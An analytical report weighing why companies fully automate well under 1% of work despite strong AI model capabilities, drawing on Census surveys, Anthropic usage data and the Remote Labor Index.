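# Why companies automate far fewer tasks than AI models seem able to do

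## The question and the three explanations

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Earlier machines, from power looms to industrial robots, took over mostly physical and routine work. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, images and code, extended automation to writing, programming, analysis and other office work.

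The best models now do things that very few people can. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that a system of about 1,000 cooperating AI programs had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). Companies' everyday use of AI is modest by comparison. That same month Progress Software, which owns the data-analysis platform Domo, disclosed that only about 5% of the platform's business customers let AI run workflows automatically, while about 90% mainly use it to explore and query data (商傳媒, 2026, *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程*). In a survey of senior executives in four countries, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

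Part of the contrast comes from the way researchers test models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks (standard tests for AI) often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, that they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test itself. A high score can therefore overstate what a model does at work. But testing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the best models scored 65% on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, the research group where the three writers work, even when judged by the standards it expects of its staff. That is far above 5%, even allowing for the different things the two figures measure.

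There are three competing explanations for why companies still automate far fewer tasks than AI models seem able to do. The models may still fall short of what real work requires (the model gap). The software that connects a model to a company's data, tools and checks may be missing or poor (the application-layer gap). Or companies may be slow to adopt systems that already work and to reorganise around them (the diffusion gap).

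### Tasks, jobs and automation

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as settling an invoice dispute. A job is a bundle of tasks. A clerk who settles invoice disputes also chases missing purchase orders, answers the auditor and trains new colleagues. A firm can therefore automate many tasks without removing a single job, so employment figures are a poor measure of automation.

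Full automation means that a machine does a task from start to finish, with no person doing or checking each instance. Under augmentation, a person still does the task or is responsible for each instance, and the machine helps. This distinction is stricter than everyday usage. If a program drafts 500 refund decisions a day and a clerk approves them one by one, that is augmentation, even if the clerk changes only five. If the clerk instead reads a sample of twenty at the end of the week, the refunds are fully automated. The two cases differ in checking cost, the human time and money needed to find out whether the machine's output is right.

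An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, without a person prompting each step. The application layer is the software around the agent that gives the model context, tools, permissions, checks and a way to pass on exceptions. In the invoice dispute, the context is the contract, the purchase order and the delivery note. The tools let the model look up payments and issue a credit, and a permission caps the credit at, say, $500. A check compares the credit with the contract price, and anything odd goes to a named person.

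Domo is an example of such software. Its agents have only the access rights of the user who starts them, and administrators can further restrict the data sources and tools and read a log of every action. Joe Clark, a software engineering director at Progress, told the press that a model may answer the same question differently at different times. His remedy for this weakness in the model is to have the software calculate a business figure once and store it as a fixed column, so that every agent reads the same number.

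### The strongest case for each

The three-way split comes from the study of how technologies spread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied it to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products on them, and adopting those products, each of which has its own limits on how fast it can happen. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives an example in which a company trains a new language model, another firm builds a better legal research tool on it, and then somebody has to persuade law firms to use the tool.

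According to the model-gap explanation, the first step is not finished. The test is whether the model would succeed with the same context, tools and time as a good worker. If it would not, neither better software nor bolder management will help much. A model that can prove theorems may still fail to process an invoice, where one unrecovered error can spoil the whole task. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, such as recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

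The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case most bluntly in a December 2025 essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope" that glosses over the abilities models lack. Quoting the writer Steven Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants join a foreign economy at once, without a long wait for "diffusion". In his view, an equally able model should find this even easier, because it could read a company's whole message archive in minutes. A firm that had vetted one copy would also have vetted them all, whereas every human hire is somewhat risky. Firms hire people constantly, so he reasoned that they should already be using any model worth hiring.

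Patel argues that models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the reply misses why people are useful. He says that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a worker makes a hundred such judgements a day, which change from one day to the next. Nobody, in his view, will build a training pipeline for each one.

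The immigrant comparison has a weakness, because firms have employed people for centuries and the contracts, insurance, professional licences and line managers an immigrant needs already exist. A company that gives a task to an AI system has to work out the equivalents. Patel also wrote a year ago, and since then the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of whole freelance projects, has risen from a few percent to 41.3%. Still, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who favour another explanation, partly agree with him. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

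The question that separates the application-layer gap from the other two explanations is whether the same model would succeed inside better software. On this explanation, companies can't use a model's ability until somebody builds software that draws on it, task by task, because each company has its own databases, approval limits and unwritten exceptions. Narayanan argues in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, under the heading "Big gap between models and products", that an evaluation of a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Model makers agree that some of their models' ability goes unused. Adapt's *OpenAI enterprise AI report*, a post by a software vendor, quotes OpenAI as writing that models "are capable of far more than most organizations have embedded into workflows". Both companies sell AI, so the remark is unsurprising, and it fits slow adoption just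 as well as missing software.

Better evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index itself. In the mid-2026 round, the testers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026). It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. Only the software around the model changed between passes, not the model itself. It is hard to tell how much the loop raised the scores, though, because that round also had newer models and larger budgets.

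The diffusion gap raises the question of whether automation would keep rising for years if models and products stopped improving tomorrow. People can think it would without doubting the models or the software. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, treats adoption as only the beginning of deployment. Firms must then find out where the technology is useful, reorganise production around it, and make complementary investments in the data, training and redesigned work it needs before it pays off. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, adds that actual use depends on managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and governance rules.

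Firms can be far along in buying AI systems and have hardly started reorganising around them. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reports that 79% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy Genpact had agents in production, while 9% had finished changing how the business operates. Genpact sells help with such changes, so it has a reason to find that firms need that help. A bigger problem is that nobody can test this explanation directly, because models keep improving. The evidence has to come from older technologies, or from tasks that models and products could already handle some years ago.

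### Three shares that multiply

The three gaps fit into one piece of accounting. Measure work by the time people spend on it, or would spend if no machine did it. Then

share of work fully automated = model share × software share × adoption share

The model share is the part of all work that the model can do at the required standard. The software share is the part of that work for which working software exists. Of the work that software covers, the adoption share is the part done in firms that have adopted the software and reorganised around it. The equation holds by definition, whatever the causes, because each share is a fraction of the work counted in the previous one.

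In an invented example, the model share is 0.4, the software share 0.3 and the adoption share 0.25. The product is 0.03, so firms have fully automated 3% of work, although the model could do 40% of it. Closing one gap completely and leaving the others unchanged would raise automation to 7.5% with a perfect model (0.3 × 0.25), 10% with complete software (0.4 × 0.25) or 12% with complete adoption (0.4 × 0.3).

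None of these comes near 100%. The three gains, taken one at a time, add up to 20.5 percentage points of the 97-point shortfall, and the rest appears only when two or more shares rise together. It therefore makes little sense to ask which gap is the single cause. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which lets us roughly attribute 26% of the shortfall in the example to the model gap, 34% to software and 40% to diffusion. To predict what will happen next, we need to know which share would raise the total most and soonest if it moved. Suppose the model share doubles to 0.8 within a year while the adoption share rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The better model alone raises automation from 3% to 6%, while wider adoption alone raises it only to 3.6%, even though diffusion was the larger gap to begin with.

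### Where the arithmetic misleads

The shares being multiplied are not independent. A better model needs less software around it. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse can work in an old accounting program without a special connection, and a model that writes code can build the missing connection. The latter is already common. In a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), *The state of AI in 2026*, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. Adoption also helps improve the software, since the firms that buy the first, clumsy products pay for the next ones.

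Better models can also abruptly change how a firm divides up its work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that the firm groups into tasks. When AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, a person needs to verify only the final output, so a longer chain spreads one check over more work. A small gain in quality can make a long chain worthwhile, and the firm then regroups many steps at once. Chains stay short when steps suited to AI are scattered among steps that are not. Consistent with this, the paper finds that among workflows equally open to AI, those whose suitable steps were more scattered used it less.

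*The Security Cost of Intelligence*, another theoretical paper of 2026, describes an effect in the opposite direction. A more capable system can do more damage when something goes wrong, so a firm whose controls lag behind may do best to deploy the better model less. In the paper's model, the value V that a firm gets is half the square of its best level of deployment α, or V = α²/2. If an upgrade lowers α from 0.6 to 0.5 (invented figures), value falls from 0.18 to 0.125, and the firm does better to keep the old model. The result assumes no pressure from competitors, which is rare for real firms. Even so, it suggests that a rising model share could, for a while, pull the adoption share down.

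Another difficulty is that the identity has no term for price. Robots illustrate this better than language models do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. The simplest solution is to include cost in the "required standard", including the cost of checking the machine's work, so that a machine that does the task for three times the clerk's wage does not count as able to do it.

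Finally, 100% automation is the wrong benchmark. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a cost-minimising firm to find when partial automation costs less than full automation, given how accurate the work must be and how complex it is. Where AI takes over a few concentrated subtasks and people keep the rest, productivity can rise without a proportional loss of jobs. Firms may prefer to stay with augmentation for such tasks, in which case part of the difference between 3% and 100% is not a shortfall in automation.

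### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what one should see if a single gap did most of the work.

| | Model gap | Application-layer gap | Diffusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small firms** | Automate about as much of a given kind of task as large firms, since both can rent the same model | Lag where a task needs custom software; catch up once a ready-made product exists | Start later than large firms, but new firms with no old routines to undo overtake them |
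| **AI companies themselves** | Run into the same limits as everyone else, a few months later | Far ahead where they have built tools for themselves, ordinary elsewhere | Far ahead in every department, payroll included |
| **A new model release** | Automation jumps within weeks, in many firms at once | Little happens until new products arrive; new software on old models also brings gains | No visible jump; a slow rise that continues even without releases |
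| **Two firms using the same model** | Automate similar shares of similar tasks | Differ, until the laggard buys the other's software | Differ even with the same software, depending on how far each has redesigned its work |

Some of these predictions are hard to test, including the one about firm size. According to US Census figures for October 2026, reported in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. This difference seems to count against the model gap, but it may partly reflect the survey question, which covers AI use in *any* business function. A large firm has more functions in which it could use AI.

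AI companies should be the clearest test of the three explanations, because they get the best models first, can build whatever software they like and hardly need convincing to use AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish an estimate of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. But this estimate doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because all three allow an AI company to be ahead in research and coding. They differ on how much the company would automate its payroll and procurement, which the estimate doesn't cover.

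The McKinsey survey gives some evidence against the model gap as an explanation. The share of respondents from smaller organisations who report scaling up agents stayed at 22% from 2025 to 2026, even though new releases improved the models a great deal. But the figure counts organisations, so it would not change if a firm that already used agents widely doubled the work its agents do.

Comparing two firms that use the same model comes closest to a controlled experiment, but each firm chooses both its software and how it works. *How Organizations Use AI* suggests that larger firms, and those richer in intangible assets such as data and know-how, adopt AI earlier and are better placed to fit it into their work. Such firms are likely to have better software too, so the comparison separates the application-layer gap from the diffusion gap only where both firms bought the same product.

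## How much work firms have handed to AI

Most of what researchers know about companies' use of AI comes from surveys about whether a firm uses it at all. A firm where one employee polishes emails in ChatGPT can answer yes, even if it has automated nothing. AI use is common and still spreading, but far fewer firms report that AI has taken over a task from an employee.

### The Census Bureau's count

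The largest of these surveys is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm answers at most once every twelve weeks. In September 2023, when the Bureau first asked about AI, 3.7% of firms reported using it in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". By September 2025 the rate was 10%, according to EIG, an American think tank.

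In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in "any of its business functions". A law firm that used AI for marketing but not for legal work should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The next result jumped to 17.3%, mostly because of the new wording, so growth curves need to treat the data before and after the change separately.

The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" and reminds them of the old name. The change seems to have confused few people. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table kept by the consultant Kent Applied, puts the national rate at 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, the last period under the old name. The rate was 24.2% in the next two weeks and 25.0% in the two weeks to November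 1. One firm in four now uses AI for something, up nearly eight percentage points in a year.

Larger firms generally use AI more. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, the rate was 27.9% for firms with 50 to 99 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249, and 40.7% for those with 250 or more. But firms with one to four employees (23.3%) were slightly ahead of those with five to nine (21.1%). Differences between industries are just as wide. In early May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

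### What firms use it for

From November 2025 to February 2026 the Bureau added a longer set of questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function. The Bureau listed 15 functions, such as finance, marketing and customer service, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer.

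Employees' own use was similarly narrow. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some employees had started using AI without their employer. Where workers used generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), 65% of firms reported that they used it for at most three kinds of task. Writing or editing was by far the most common, at 85%.

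The Bureau also asked how AI had changed employees' tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of users relied on AI only to augment tasks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), an economist's summary of the same data, reports that 44% of firms using AI said it supplemented work an employee already did, 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had been doing. The two accounts are consistent if the 66% covers only users who reported some effect on tasks, which would be about half of all users. Tabarrok's 10% is more useful here because it is a share of all firms that use AI.

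Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number, 22% a moderate number and 7.1% a large number. The moderate and large shares were up from 13% and 2.4% two years earlier. Still, if 18% of American firms use AI and 10% of those have replaced tasks, only about one firm in 800 has replaced a large number.

When asked how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 95.7% of firms reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers from the winter of 2023–24 were almost the same. A question about headcount can miss posts that a firm leaves empty, and people at 58 companies, interviewed by Anthropic's researchers for *Working with AI* (2026), described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Bonney and colleagues found decreases more often among firms that used AI in many functions and had invested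 in changing their operations. After accounting for these factors, they found no significant link between employees' own use of AI and job cuts.

By Tabarrok's count, 64% of firms that had adopted AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. The diffusion gap would explain these figures, but so would AI that was good for drafting emails and little else, since firms don't need to redesign departments for that.

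The reasons non-users give are not conclusive either. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said it did not apply to their operations, according to the Independent Tribune, a local newspaper. Roughly 22% cited lack of knowledge, a similar share cited worries about privacy or security, and only 7% cited cost. "Not applicable" is hard to interpret because it may be right for a roofing company, but an owner who does not know what AI can do would give the same answer.

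Larger companies gave more specific reasons for not investing in AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, whose median firm had 118 employees. More than 40% of the companies had not invested in AI in 2025. Asked why, 42% called the technology too immature and 36% cited an untrained workforce. The first answer is evidence for the model gap or the application-layer gap, and the second is evidence for the diffusion gap. The executives answered at the end of 2025, so their judgement of the technology is a year old.

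### Many users, little time

Surveys of executives produce much higher rates of use. Yotzov and colleagues, cited earlier for finding little effect on jobs and productivity, worked with central banks to question senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Their survey, carried out between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text.

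More than two thirds of the respondents, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, used AI themselves in a typical week. They averaged 1.5 hours, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. That figure measures time spent using AI, not the amount of work AI has taken over.

The finding of little effect on productivity is based on sales per employee, which is a coarse measure. If AI saves a manager an hour a week and the manager uses it to check a contract more carefully, sales may not change. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity up by 1.4% and employment down by 0.7% on average. American employees who answered the same questions expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

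The best evidence on individual tasks comes from workers. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran four waves of a national online survey in the United States between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents saw the ten most important tasks that a government database lists for their occupation. They marked the tasks they actually did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The answers show what share of the people who do each task regularly use generative AI for it.

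Bick and colleagues describe the result as "widespread but shallow". Two in five tasks had rates above 20%, but no task was above 70%. People who do nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI, even though in most cases they could buy the same models. This difference is hard to explain by the model gap alone. Researchers rate clerical and administrative tasks high for how much AI could help, but actual use is low. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face privacy or compliance rules. They also found that people who already used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, so use may deepen with experience.

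British data show the same pattern at the firm level. The ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office, found that among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI had almost tripled since late 2023. Over the same period, the average number of AI technologies per business rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6.

### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

Estimates of how many American firms use AI differ widely, even for the same few weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025.

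| Survey | Who answers | What counts | What the percentage is a share of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI at work | Workers | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders | Large language models | Workers, by their employer's answer | 54% |
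| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders | Any AI | Workers, by their employer's answer | 78% |

The surveys count different units, and weighting each firm by its workforce gives a higher rate of AI use because large firms use AI more. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Applying the October 2026 Census rates to these size classes suggests that about 23% of firms use AI and that those firms employ about 34% of workers.

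The share of workers whose employer uses AI is also different from the share who use it themselves. If ten people at a company with 1,000 employees use a chatbot, the Survey of Business Uncertainty would count all 1,000 as working at a firm that uses AI, while a survey of individuals would count ten. This helps explain why 54% of workers are at firms that use language models but only 41% use generative AI themselves. Only 12% of workers use it daily.

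Weighting firms by employment raises Bonney and colleagues' figure from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. These differences in unit and sample therefore can't explain most of the gap, though Allen thinks they are probably the main reason for it. Allen also lists several other possible causes. Firms may think the Census Bureau is asking about substantial use, because for two years it asked only about producing goods and services. About 10% to 11% of them answer that they do not know. Senior leaders probably know more about their whole firm, but they may also feel some pressure to report that it uses AI.

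Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the business AI adoption rate at 46.6%, based on what businesses spend. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software, and its customers are probably keener on new software than the average American business.

These numbers are all valid, but they measure different aspects of AI use. The Census figure is the best estimate of how many firms use AI, and the survey of individuals is the best estimate of how many people use it at work. Allen treats the figure from senior leaders as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools. Because all of them measure use, even a rate of 78% is compatible with almost no automation.

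### What Anthropic's usage records show

AI companies have a different kind of evidence in their records of what customers ask the models to do. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) looked at how businesses use Anthropic's model Claude through its programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software call the model directly. Automation made up 77% of this use, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai, where people type to the model themselves.

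Anthropic counts an exchange as automation when a user hands over a task and the model completes it with little back-and-forth, or when the user only sends back corrections. It counts an exchange as augmentation when the user asks for explanations, works on a draft with the model, or wants comments on finished work. On this definition, a translator who has Claude translate a contract and then reads every line has automated the task. Under the stricter definition of full automation, that is augmentation, because a person still checks each instance. The records end when the model returns its output, so they can't show whether a person checked it.

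Anthropic (2026) reported that automation still dominated API use in November 2025, and that office and administrative tasks, such as processing documents and managing email, had grown by three percentage points to 13% of API use. On Claude.ai, automation fell back to 45% and augmentation rose to 52%. In its next report, covering February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that automation on the API had "decreased sharply", although it described the shift toward augmentation as slight in the introduction.

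The fall in the automated share does not show that businesses were taking work back from AI, because the volume of automated work can grow while its share of the total falls. Part of the fall may come from the mix of traffic. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of traffic, and it breaks one piece of work into many small calls. Over the same three months, the shares of API traffic that went to automated sales outreach and to automated trading at least doubled.

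Later figures suggest that delegation depends heavily on the product. In data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their records. Over a third expected that within a year AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks alone. But the respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. They were also judging what AI could do, which may be far more than their employers have let it do.

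Companies also have trouble sorting such records into tasks. Bick and colleagues point out that software classifying a chat usually does not know the user's occupation, so it uses generic labels. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of chats fell under editing written documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. That category probably includes lawyers revising briefs and scientists revising papers.

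Most importantly, the 77% is a share of *AI use* and is a poor guide to the share of *work* that is automated. In an invented insurance office, people would need 4,000 hours a week to do all the work themselves. The office's software calls an AI model 10,000 times a week. In 7,700 of these calls, the model sorts an incoming email and nobody checks the result. In the other 2,300, it helps an employee with a letter or a claim. The automation share of AI use is therefore 77%. But a person takes about ten seconds to sort an email, so the automated calls replace only about 21 hours of work, or 0.5% of the total. If each letter or claim takes ten minutes, AI assists with another 383 hours. People still do, or are responsible for, all the work except the email sorting.

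A count of calls would instead understate automation if one of those calls started an agent that did three days of accounting unsupervised. Measuring how much of a firm's work AI has taken over requires knowing how long each task takes a person.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The most quoted number, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in the summer of 2025. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly known AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The sample was not random, and firms whose staff attend conferences and agree to interviews are probably more interested in AI than most.

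The 95% figure covers tools that a firm builds or buys for a particular kind of work, not general chatbots. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four put a tool into production, a failure rate of 75%. Nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

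The definition of success was also demanding, since users or executives had to have noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saves each clerk twenty minutes a day without changing the company's accounts could easily count as a failure. The sample behind the 5% is small as well. If the figure comes from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations, and even in a proper random sample, three out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 16%.

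The report suggests that in the first half of 2025, few organisations like those it studied had a custom AI tool with a visible financial effect, which agrees with the Census data. It doesn't show that 95% of AI projects fail, and it is weak evidence about late 2026, after more than a year of better models. A pilot's failure also doesn't show what caused it. The researchers blamed tools that did not retain feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, which could be a weakness of the model or of the software around it.

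### How much is fully automated

The Census supplement is the best starting point for an estimate because the Bureau asked firms both whether AI had taken over employees' tasks and roughly how many. Firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, and about 10% of those firms had replaced a task. Tabarrok notes that weighting the answers by employment changes little, so firms where AI had replaced any task employed about 3.2% of workers. If the answers are right, AI had taken over at most about 3% of employees' work by early 2026, and the share would be that high only if AI had taken over all the work at those firms.

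A more realistic figure requires guesses about what firms meant by a small, moderate or large number of tasks. If these mean 2%, 10% and 30% of a firm's work, the average across the firms that replaced tasks is 0.71 × 2% + 0.22 × 10% + 0.07 × 30%, or 5.7%. Multiplying this by 3.2% gives about 0.2% of all work.

These answers are from last winter, and use has since grown by a factor of about 1.4. Assuming that the share of users that replace tasks and the amount they replace have both doubled too, the estimate rises to 1% and the ceiling to about 9%. Some firms will have reported a task as taken over although an employee still approves every result, which makes the estimate too high. Others will not know what their staff have automated, and a new firm that gave its bookkeeping to AI on the first day never had an employee to replace, which makes the estimate too low.

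Productivity gains give a rough check on how much work AI does alone. If AI did 1% of the work with nobody involved, the same staff could produce about 1% more. The finance executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025. Their own figures for revenue and headcount imply smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Full automation probably accounts for only part of these gains, since they also include work that people did with AI's help. But the revenue-based figures may understate automation, because the time AI saves may increase sales only later or not at all.

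The fully automated share is therefore most likely between a few tenths of a percent and 1% of work, with the higher end more plausible for late 2026. This is consistent with 5% of Domo's customers letting AI run workflows automatically, because that figure counts a customer with one automated workflow the same as one with fifty. No survey measures the fully automated share directly. To do so, a survey would have to establish how many hours each task would take by hand and whether a person still checks each result.

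## Whether models can finish whole pieces of real work

If models can't do most work to the standard employers require, that explains why firms have fully automated 1% of it or less. Dwarkesh Patel took this position in December 2025, when he dismissed talk of slow adoption as an excuse for abilities the models lack, above all the ability to learn on the job. The essay that Grilo reposted also contains a related argument about how AI companies teach their models to work.

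### Practice data and learning on the job

At the time, AI companies were adding workplace skills to their models more or less one by one. Suppliers built them practice environments, simulated settings where a model attempts a task repeatedly and is scored each time. One environment might teach it to use a web browser, another to build a financial model in Excel. Patel thought the spending on these environments showed that the companies did not expect models to learn on the job soon, as people do, since that would make the advance training pointless. People, he noted, do not rehearse every program they might one day have to use. If models were not about to learn this way, he reasoned, AI that can do whatever a person can was still some way off.

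Companies now pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and example answers for models to imitate. The researcher Beren Millidge compared this to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into program rules.

On this view, the model gap comes partly from a shortage of practice data. A model gets good at work that somebody has turned into a scored exercise, and nobody has done that for most of the work in a company. Patel agreed that, for browsers and other common tools, it is more efficient to teach a skill once, during training, than to have the model learn it again at every customer. But he thought people underrate how many of the skills in an ordinary job are specific to one company, and he saw no efficient way for a model to pick those up.

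He also noted that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies' revenue was, by his estimate, about four orders of magnitude below what a true substitute for those workers would earn. This is weak evidence that the models themselves fall short, because a fully capable model would also earn little if nobody had built the software around it or if firms were slow to buy.

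A test that gives the model a fresh start on every task can't measure the kind of learning Patel has in mind, so the few tests that now measure learning itself are more useful. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. The results suggest that they struggle to, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Its agents work through connected professional assignments, so what an agent learns in one can help it with the next.

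Models can handle some material they have had little chance to study. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from barely winning to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old and models have learned a lot about it, so the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out this year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and top human players win about 95% of runs there. Still, the models had clearly done more than memorise advice about the old game.

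Much therefore depends on whether a strong general model needs to learn on the job. It may not if the instructions can contain everything relevant to the task. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, came close to this view in November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He found its remaining weaknesses harder to describe than before because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts. But his definition leaves out working with other people and, as he acknowledged, most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

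### Paid freelance projects

Freelance work is a good test for models that don't learn on the job, because freelancers often start out knowing little about the client. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable ones, which left 240. Each has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished product. The projects include product design, architecture, video, audio, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

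An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. The team first tried detailed checklists for each project, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

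Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is limited evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the AI work in the first round failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

The automation rate also counts every project equally, whatever it is worth. Mazeika and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set falls if each project goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can complete it:

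autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

In a hypothetical set of ten projects, nine logos cost $100 each and one animated film costs $2,100, for a total of $3,000. If an AI makes acceptable logos for $10 each but fails at the film, its automation rate is 90%. The set now costs $90 + $2,100 = $2,190, so autoflation, the percentage fall in the total cost, is 27%. The automation rate can therefore overstate how much clients would save.

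In October 2025 the best agent automated six of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.17% (ten projects). In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported higher rates for newer models, with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

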